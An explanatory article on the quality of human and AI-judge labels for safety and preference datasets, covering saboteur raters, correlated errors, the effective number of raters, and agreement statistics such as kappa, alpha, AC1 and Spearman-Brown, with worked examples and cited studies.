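How much majority voting protects a whole dataset from saboteurs depends on how accurate the honest raters are. Suppose that 2% of a large pool are saboteurs who always answer wrongly, and that the project assigns items at random. If honest raters are right 80% of the time, the saboteurs lower accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, both with single ratings and with a three-person majority, because honest raters split on many items and one bad vote then often decides the label. If honest raters are right 95% of the time, the loss is 1.9 points with single ratings and only 0.6 with a three-person majority.

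The choice of rule also determines what a hostile rater can do. Under an any-flag rule, one person can get every safe item they see marked harmful, but can't hide a harmful item that somebody else catches. Under a majority rule, one person can do neither unless the others are split. If a coordinated group tries to corrupt preference data, voting offers little protection once the group supplies most of the votes on an item.

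Reliability weights should expose a hostile rater, one who deliberately gives wrong answers. In principle, Dawid-Skene can even use those answers, because someone who is always wrong on a yes-or-no question reveals the right answer. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that this fails if too many raters are hostile, since the model can no longer distinguish them from the honest ones. Simpler weights may fail with far fewer hostile raters. The retail simulation also tested a rule that scored raters by their agreement with the consensus, and with three votes per item, its hostile raters kept close to the maximum weight. Each rater's own vote made up a third of the consensus, which was wrong on a fifth of the items.

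Many projects therefore look for bad raters directly. Homan and colleagues searched for people who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer over and over, or took a suspiciously short or long time. They then read those raters' responses before deciding whom to exclude, and removed 31 people. Reading the responses is important because a careful rater who notices things the others miss may also disagree often.

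## Keeping raters independent, and the cost of shared errors

Having several people rate an item corrects one rater's mistake only if the others don't make the same one. Majority votes and most methods that weight raters by reliability therefore assume that raters err independently, meaning that one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another rater's mistake on it more likely. Independent raters can still agree most of the time, because two accurate people will usually both be right.

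### Procedures for independent rating

Raters should record their answers without seeing anyone else's. A rater who can see two "safe" votes has a reason to click "safe" as well, so the third vote adds little to the first two. Suggestions from software have the same effect. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, showed raters a language model's answers only after the raters had entered their own. This kept the first judgement independent, and the model's answers could still reveal things that people had overlooked.

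Software should assign items to raters at random. If raters pick their own items, those who can tolerate violent material will probably rate most of it, and every rating on a violent item will come from someone with an unusually high tolerance. Each rater should also see the items in a different order. Otherwise everyone will see the same mild threat right after the same graphic one.

In preference comparisons, the software should randomize the order of the two responses separately for each rater, not just once per item, because a judge may favor whichever response comes first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found this bias in all nine language models on a test panel, even though their instructions warned against it. If five raters share the bias and all see response A first, all five votes are biased toward A. Showing response B first to about half of them mostly cancels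 the effect.

No small group should rate a whole batch. If the same three people judge all 5,000 items in a harm category, any habit they share will affect the entire category. Drawing a new trio for each item keeps one trio's shared habits from affecting every item. The work can't be spread too thinly, though, because Dawid and Skene's method needs many ratings from each person to estimate their reliability. A cap of 300 items per rater would require 50 people for this batch and still provide enough ratings to assess each of them.

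### How raters come to share errors

Detailed guidelines usually raise agreement, but they also spread the guideline writer's judgement to every rater. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to treat any answer about drug doses as medical advice, which the model should refuse to give. Five raters following this rule will all reject a response that repeats the dose printed on a packet of painkillers. They are right to do so if the company meant to rule out such answers. But if the writer didn't think of packet doses, all five ratings repeat one person's oversight, and so will any further ratings under the same guidelines. A project could look for such oversights by giving a sample of items to people who know the policy's purpose but not its detailed rules, then reading the cases where they disagree with the regular raters.

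Hiring can narrow the range of judgement before rating begins. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected raters with a high rate of agreement with each other (76%) when training GPT-3. Selecting for agreement removes careless people, but also careful people who see things differently. Such screening doesn't always produce a more uniform group. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with each other slightly less often than the unscreened ones.

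People who work for one vendor share its training, pay rules and supervisors, which may be why the two vendors behind HelpSteer3-Preference produced such different rating habits. Shared chat channels, such as the one InstructGPT's contractors used for edge cases, also make raters' labels more alike. Answers given there improve everyone's labels when they are careful, but put the same error into all of them when they are hasty. If raters use the channel to compare verdicts on items they are still rating, their ratings are no longer independent.

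*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material or stressful work could change which responses raters prefer. Workers may move between safety labelling and preference comparisons at the same vendor, so strain from the first task could affect the second, and the preferences of raters under the same strain could shift together. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but doesn't measure the effect.

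Even careless raters can err in the same direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistent answers in two preference datasets were skewed in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random clicking could contribute to a shift like this. If most items deserve a harm score of 10, raters who click at random will average about 50, which raises the average score of nearly every item.

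### Raters who consult the same AI tools

If five raters ask the same chatbot, they may all repeat its opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of AI suggestions on 410 crowdworkers, who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each excerpt. Some groups saw tags proposed by a language model, while others saw no suggestions.

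In the main experiment, which used 200 excerpts from New York, 40% of the tags that GPT-4 proposed were chosen by at least three of the five unassisted raters. When the raters could see the proposals, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share chosen by all five raters rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made raters more confident. They also changed the content of the data. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared 4 times in the unassisted majority labels and 19 times in one assisted version.

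Suggestions of this kind are especially harmful to test sets. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its answers had not changed. A safety benchmark built this way would partly grade a model against its own suggestions. The study used crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, so the effect could be weaker for experts or for questions with clear answers.

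It is harder to tell how many raters consult AI without permission. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 participants in a study on the crowdwork platform Prolific said they had used language models in some of their survey work. By contrast, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool.

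These figures all concern written answers, and the rate of AI use could be higher or lower for ratings. Clicking "safe" takes less effort than asking a chatbot, but a rater comparing two long technical responses may be tempted to paste both into a chatbot. A click also leaves little evidence of AI use. The researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues mostly recognised AI use by an AI-like writing style or unusually fast work, and only the speed of work can be checked for ratings. Among researchers who had noticed AI use and taken precautions against it, about two thirds had warned workers not to use it and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. These precautions can reduce AI use but not eliminate it.

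### The effective number of raters

We can measure the harm from shared errors as an equivalent loss of raters. Suppose each of K raters is wrong on a share q of items. A rater's error score on an item is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of this score across items is v = q(1 − q). If the error scores of any two raters have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρv.

The variance of the average error of K raters is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by K². There are K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, because each pair counts twice:

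Var(average) = [Kv + K(K − 1)ρv] / K² = (v / K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With independent raters, ρ is zero and the variance is v/K. If K_eff is the number of independent raters who would give the same variance as the correlated group, then v/K_eff must equal the expression above, so:

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Five raters with an error correlation of 0.3 therefore count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent raters. As K grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no number of raters with this correlation can count as more than about 3.3.

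| Error correlation | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 between two raters' errors can more than double how often both are wrong. If each rater is wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%, so when one is wrong, there is a 44% chance that the other is too.

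Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters have no contact with each other. In the earlier example of a threat in unfamiliar slang, the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.17 across the whole set only because the same item misleads them all. Hiding their answers from one another wouldn't lower the correlation, but adding a rater who knows the slang would.

The effective number describes how noisy the average is, but the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how the errors overlap. For example, if all the raters rely on the same cue for 30% of items and judge the rest independently, and are right 80% of the time in both cases, the correlation between their errors is 0.3. A majority of five is then right 90% of the time, compared with 94% for fully independent raters. Adding more raters who share the cue cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 94%.

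A persistent shift in raters' preferences is a separate problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging does not remove it, even if each rater's state is independent of the others'. If tiredness makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to choose the shorter response, a thousand raters will give a very precise estimate that is 10 points off.

A project can estimate ρ if it has some items with trusted answers and several ratings on each. From these it calculates q, the share of individual ratings that are wrong, and b, the share of rater pairs in which both are wrong. Then ρ = (b − q²) / (q(1 − q)). An agreement rate alone is not enough, as the example of 73% agreement showed. Errors in the trusted answers can also make the estimate wrong.

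### Nine AI judges, about two votes

To find out how independent AI judges are, Kohli tested nine language models from seven families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's label counted as wrong if it differed from their most common one.

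Each of the nine models was wrong on between 28% and 36% of items. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of independent models of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were right on 29% of items, and all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

The majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model, and the results were similar or worse on three other datasets. Two of these also test reasoning about short texts, and the third, RewardBench, tests the ability to pick the better of two responses.

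| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective number of nine judges | Majority vote | Best single model | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction accounts for some items being harder than others, as measured by how much people disagreed about them. Changing the wording, reversing the list of options and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number on the main test. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Reweighting the votes didn't solve the problem either. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main test, slightly below a plain majority vote.

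Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. Two models from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so better models may not be more independent.

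Repeated ratings from one model are even less independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated answers, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

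A panel can still be worth having when its members share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single member. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt.

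For a team that wants to replace several human raters with a panel of AI judges, the most worrying result is how often the panel was wrong when it was unanimous. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Many projects would accept such items without a human check, so, as with adjudication, people should also review a random sample of them. The panel's low effective number of votes doesn't by itself prove that human raters would do better, since two votes' worth of accurate judgement can beat five votes from people who are often wrong.

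When a label is in doubt, another opinion from the same kind of judge may add almost no information. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) looked at test items designed to mislead AI judges. Later judgements supported the original label 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. Agreement therefore raised the odds that the label was correct by less than half a percent.

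A different source of evidence can help more. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave two AI models background notes with the wrong publication date for *The Hobbit*. Both then supported the wrong label for a claim about the date. A third model, which looked up the evidence without seeing the notes, corrected the label. The full test covered only 40 claims, and a simple rule also got all 40 right, at a higher cost. That rule was to ask for a new label and call in the third model whenever the new label differed from the old one. In fact-checking, *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly checks the panel's riskiest "accept" verdicts against sources.

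### How correlated human raters are

Kohli's study offers only weak evidence that people are more independent than AI judges. It estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But the study uses the human majority as its answer key, so a mistake that most people share counts as right, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. The ten labels also came from the pooled answers of all 100 people, so the estimate can't detect habits that particular raters share across items.

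The same answer key makes some of the models' errors debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that people disagreed about most, and on 22 no answer had the support of half the people. These debatable items don't fully explain the correlation, though, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent models on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

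An experiment with more clear-cut right answers found that people's judgements were about as alike as machines'. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition networks identify objects in 4,800 pictures, some obscured by visual noise. The estimated correlation between two judges' underlying confidence in each label was around 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. Because these figures measure confidence, they can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number, and identifying objects in noisy pictures is very different from judging harm. Still, they suggest that human raters can have strongly correlated errors even when they work separately.

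### Mixing people and AI judges

In the same experiment, the correlation between a person and a network was only about 0.4. People and networks tended to have difficulty with different pictures, so a mixed pair was often more accurate than two people or two networks. This advantage could disappear when one member of the pair was much less accurate than the other. For example, pairing a person with an old, inaccurate network didn't always beat pairing two people.

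In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Replacing one physician with either of the two best models improved the result for groups of any size.

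The formula shows how a panel of both people and AI judges could help. Suppose all raters are equally accurate, and the error correlation is 0.4 between two people and between two AI judges, but 0.2 between a person and an AI judge. Five people count as 1.9 independent raters. Three people and two AI judges have an average correlation of 0.28 across their ten pairs, so they count as 2.4.

The gain depends on people and models making different mistakes, which they don't always do. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) compared labels of what speakers in a dialogue intended and found that language models and crowdworkers tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement made the labels look better than they were. Kohli treats mixed panels of people and language models as an open question. A safety team can test its own combination on items that experts have already settled, by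 comparing how strongly errors correlate between people and AI judges with how strongly they correlate within each group. The human raters have to answer before they see any AI output, or the test will measure how readily they follow it.

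## Measuring disagreement between raters

A project can measure disagreement only on items that at least two people have rated. Suppose raters call 75% of a set of responses safe and 25% unsafe. Every response might divide raters three to one, or raters might all agree that half the responses are safe and split evenly on the other half. With one rating per item, both cases give the same 75/25 total. With two ratings per item, the project can tell them apart, because two raters would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) in the first case and 75% of the time in the second.

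If half the items cause all the disagreement, a team can find and study those items, or rewrite the guideline behind them. If raters disagree equally on every item, the problem may be the question they have to answer.

Raters only need to overlap on part of the dataset. A random sample of 400 items with two ratings each gives the overall agreement rate to within about four percentage points, but it doesn't show which of the remaining items raters would disagree on.

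### Percent agreement and the corrections for chance

Percent agreement, written P_o, is the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs. Some sources use a stricter definition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, defines raw agreement as the share of items on which all raters agree. If three raters are unanimous on 60 of 100 items and split two to one on the other 40, agreement is 60% by this definition and 73% when averaged over pairs, so a reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

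Raters who never read the items would still agree some of the time, and more often when one answer is common. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. It applies to two raters who have judged the same items:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose one rater prefers response A in 60 of 100 comparisons, the other prefers it in 50, and they agree on 70. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The raters achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

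Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters, who can be different people on different items. For an item with K ratings, of which n_c gave answer c, the agreement is the share of rater pairs that match:

P_i = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (K(K − 1))

Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two raters. The agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer, so it is 1/3 when three raters split two to one and 0.6 when five split four to one. P_o is the average agreement over all items. P_e, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum of the squared shares of each answer in the pooled ratings. Kappa is then (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), as in Cohen's formula.

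Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. Alpha can be calculated even when ratings are missing, so some items can have two ratings and others five. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) used alpha because each rater had judged only some of the questions. With yes-or-no labels, many items and no missing ratings, alpha has almost the same value as Fleiss' kappa.

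Alpha also lets the researcher choose how much each disagreement counts. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For a numerical scale, researchers usually use the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Weighted kappa allows the same choice for two raters. Suppose two raters sort 30 responses into "harmless", "mildly harmful" and "severely harmful", each uses every level ten times, and they agree on 14. Ordinary kappa is 0.2 regardless of how they disagree on the other 16. With squared differences, weighted kappa is 0.6 if all 16 disagreements are between neighbouring levels, and −0.6 if all 16 are between "harmless" and "severely harmful".

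| Statistic | Raters | Missing ratings | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Allowed | Every mismatch counts the same |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Only items that both rated count | Use the weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number, fixed per item | Not allowed | Every mismatch counts the same |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Allowed | Yes, with a suitable measure of distance |

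*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among agreement statistics, recommends the intraclass correlation for scores on a continuous scale. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. James also warns that values of different statistics are not always comparable.

### A worked example with rare harm

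Suppose two raters judge the same 100 responses. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are unsafe. They disagree on the other 8, and each rater calls 4 of those unsafe.

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 90 | 4 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 92% of the responses. Each rates 94% of them safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

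With balanced classes, the raters might agree that 46 responses are safe and 46 are unsafe, and again disagree on 8, four in each direction. Agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.84.

Kappa can be zero even when raters rarely disagree. If one rater calls all 100 responses safe and the other calls 94 safe, they agree 94% of the time, which is the agreement expected by chance. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used language models to track harms from AI in social media comments, and two people checked the output. Kappa was 0.000 in some subsets because one of the two always gave the most common answer.

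### The dispute over what a low kappa means

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many researchers regard the low value as a fault in the statistic. *Move Fast and Mend Things* calls its kappas heavily deflated and relies on percent agreement and an alternative statistic called AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the paradox tends to appear once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases, and recommends AC1 above that level. In safety work, almost any sample of ordinary use would exceed it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which measured agreement between AI judges, keeps kappa and alpha but reports raw agreement beside them, because safety labels are often nearly all the same.

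Other papers treat a low kappa as a finding. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raters can reach a high percentage of agreement just by agreeing on the common negative answer, without agreeing on the harder positive cases. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) applies the same reasoning to three AI judges that often agreed on one category of answer. Their low kappas showed that this agreement was due to the imbalance in the data.

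The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, chance agreement is P_e = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "unsafe" labels. In the rare-harm example this is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.11, so AC1 is 0.91. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from every rating, as if raters might be guessing on all of them. He argues that raters guess only on the difficult ones, and that chance agreement between two raters should never exceed 0.5.

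This is a reasonable point about careful raters, but a quality check also has to catch careless ones. Suppose two people each mark a random 6% of responses as unsafe without reading any of them. They would agree 88.7% of the time. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.87, only slightly lower than for the raters in the example. A safety team that relied on AC1 alone could mistake random ratings for excellent agreement.

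Kappa has a different weakness. It changes with the mix of items even when the raters stay the same. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, independently of each other. If half the responses are harmful, they agree 79% of the time and kappa is 0.58. If 2% are harmful, agreement rises to 90% and kappa falls to 0.18. The raters are no less skilled in the second case, but their "unsafe" labels are much less trustworthy, because about three quarters of the responses each rater flags are safe. Kappa describes how well the labels separate these particular items, so the drop is informative for someone who plans to use the labels but misleading for someone who wants to assess the raters.

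The four counts in the table resolve most of the argument. In the rare-harm example, when one rater says "unsafe", the other agrees only 2 times out of 6, compared with 46 times out of 50 when the classes are balanced. Reporting this figure beside percent agreement shows the problem more clearly than either kappa or AC1. For labels with more than two answers, such as types of harm, *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends calculating kappa for each category separately, because the overall figure can hide the paradox in one category.

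Rare answers also make kappa unstable. If both raters had said "unsafe" on just two of the disputed responses, out of 100 responses in total, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. A kappa for rare harms therefore needs a confidence interval, and estimating it reliably usually takes more harmful items than a random sample provides.

### Why 0.6 is a weak standard

Many projects treat a kappa or alpha of 0.6 as the minimum for good data. The number goes back to a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They set these boundaries by their own judgement and offered no evidence for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still teaches that values above 0.6 are generally acceptable, and *Statistically Significant Results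 On Biases and Errors of LLMs* calls 0.60 an industry standard, while noting that many texts set the minimum at 0.80.

No single cut-off can suit every dataset if the same raters get agreement scores of 0.58 on one mix of items and 0.18 on another. How strong the agreement appears also depends on the statistic. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same ratings. These are "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using that scale for AC1.

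Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo argue in *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) that absolute thresholds for reliability made sense when two graduate students labelled a balanced set of texts under detailed guidelines. Crowdworkers differ much more in culture and training, the questions are more subjective, and the important answers are often rare. In the work they reviewed, reliability was typically 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for preference evaluations. A strict cut-off would have ruled out most of that research. Wong and colleagues suggest that, worse, it led builders of major datasets to stop reporting reliability at all.

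Setting a target for kappa can also distort the data, because a project can raise kappa by hiring like-minded raters or dropping difficult items. When crowdworkers agree much more than trusted experts do on the same items, Wong and colleagues treat it as a possible sign of collusion or oversimplified guidelines.

### Disagreement on a single item

Kappa and alpha describe a whole dataset, so a project that wants to find the contested items also needs a score for each item. The simplest is the vote share, the fraction of raters who chose the most common answer. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) averages this share over items and calls the result "plurality size".

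If p is the share of raters who say "unsafe", the variance of the votes is p(1 − p), which runs from 0 when they are unanimous to 0.25 when they split evenly. Entropy measures how unpredictable one rater's answer is:

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the share of raters who gave answer c.

| Votes of five raters | Vote share | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
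| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

On a yes-or-no question, all three measures rank items in the same order, so the choice between them makes little difference. The rankings diverge when there are more than two possible answers. Entropy suits unordered categories, while variance suits numerical scales because it is higher when two raters give 1 and 5 than when they give 3 and 4. Entropy is the same in both cases.

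Measures of disagreement on a single item are imprecise when it has few raters. If a quarter of the pool would call a response unsafe, three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous 44% of the time (0.75³ + 0.25³), making the response look uncontested. Sorting items by disagreement when each has three ratings therefore misses many contested items and overstates the division on others. Averages over thousands of items are much more reliable, provided the project corrects for bias. The variance among K raters is on average (K − 1)/K of the variance in the pool, so with three raters it is a third too low.

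Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether raters disagree on the same items when the question format changes. They took 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data and had 33 graduate students judge them, two per item. Each student scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, in a separate session, said which of the two was better and by how much. The amount of disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in themselves and that the format and the choice of raters matter more. That conclusion may be too strong, because with two ratings per item, chance alone would make the measured disagreement differ considerably between formats. The true correlation is therefore probably higher than 0.2.

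### The reliability of an averaged rating

Kappa and alpha estimate how far one rater's answer can be trusted to match another's. A project that averages several ratings will use something more stable, and it can calculate how much more. Treat each rating as the item's own level plus noise that differs from rater to rater. The single-rater reliability r is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items:

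r = V_item / (V_item + V_noise)

Averaging K ratings leaves V_item unchanged and divides V_noise by K. Substituting this into the equation gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

R_K = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

| Single-rater reliability | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

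Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had originally scored for similarity. They repeated the whole exercise twice with new crowdworkers to compare two complete sets of averages. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, while averages of 13 ratings reached 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula gives. Two ratings per item were enough to predict the reliability of averages of any number of ratings up to 13.

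Averaging can produce usable ratings even when individual ratings are poor. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) had crowdworkers rate the creativity of drawings by AI agents. Alpha for individual raters was 0.25, which any conventional cut-off would reject, but the average of 12 ratings reached a reliability of 0.80, as the formula predicts. The same formula applies to ratings of harm, though judging harm is very different from judging creativity. If five raters like those in the rare-harm example rated each response, and the project kept the share of "unsafe" votes as a soft label, reliability would rise from 0.29 for a single rater to 0.67.

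The formula applies to averages, including soft labels, but not to majority labels. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes. A project can still measure the reliability of majority labels directly by collecting two separate sets of K ratings on a sample of items, taking the majority for each item in each set, and calculating kappa between the two results. The researchers recommend reporting both the single-rater and the combined figure, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data people will use.

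The Spearman-Brown formula is easy to confuse with the formula for the effective number of raters, which uses the error correlation ρ in place of r. Here r is the correlation between the ratings themselves, and Spearman-Brown counts everything the raters have in common as signal, including shared errors. A high r is therefore a good sign only if the raters agree because their judgments are accurate.

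A shared mistake raises r just as a shared insight does. Suppose 30% of the variance in single ratings reflects actual harm, 10% reflects a misconception that all the raters share, and 60% is individual noise. Single-rater reliability is then 0.4, and the formula gives 0.77 for five raters. But actual harm accounts for only 58% of the variance in their averages (0.30 out of 0.52). With unlimited raters, reliability would approach 1, but that share would never exceed 75%. A reliability of 0.77 means that another five people from the same pool would produce similar averages, even if those averages are wrong.

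### Agreement within and between groups

An overall figure can also hide a division between groups of raters. If two groups each agree perfectly among themselves and always give opposite answers, the pooled agreement looks like random guessing. Prabhakaran and colleagues' GRASP framework detects such patterns with a "group association index", which divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A value near 1 means membership makes no difference, a higher value means members share a view that outsiders don't, and a value below 1 means members agree with outsiders more than with each other.

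Small groups can produce extreme ratios by chance, so the framework includes a permutation test. The researchers shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times, recalculate the index each time, and count how often a random group gives a result as extreme as the real one.

One study applied GRASP to DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations rated by 104 people. Homan and colleagues had analysed the same data. Age and gender alone showed no significant effect, but some combinations of race and gender did.

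| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Of these five indices, only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it was calculated from only nine raters. The test shows that nine raters picked at random would seldom give such a high ratio, but not that another nine White men would give the same one. A ratio can also be high when both figures are very low. In a second dataset, on offensive social media posts, the index for people over 50 in East Asia was 2.2, from an alpha of 0.137 within the group and an agreement of 0.061 with others.

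All the alphas for DICES-350 are low, and Prabhakaran and colleagues wonder whether alpha overcorrects for the imbalance between safe and unsafe labels, which was about two to one. The effect should be modest. Excluding "unsure" answers, an alpha of 0.2 with that imbalance means raters agree about 64% of the time. With balanced labels, the same agreement would give an alpha of 0.29, so most of the low value reflects real disagreement between pairs of raters.

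Cross-replication reliability measures agreement between two pools of raters who judge the same items, for example crowdworkers from two vendors. Wong and colleagues define it like Cohen's kappa, except that every pair consists of one rater from each pool. They tested it on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, collected in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them. Each pool was fairly consistent, but the two pools applied the word to different faces. Researchers who hired raters in only one of these cities would have found a respectable kappa and missed this disagreement.

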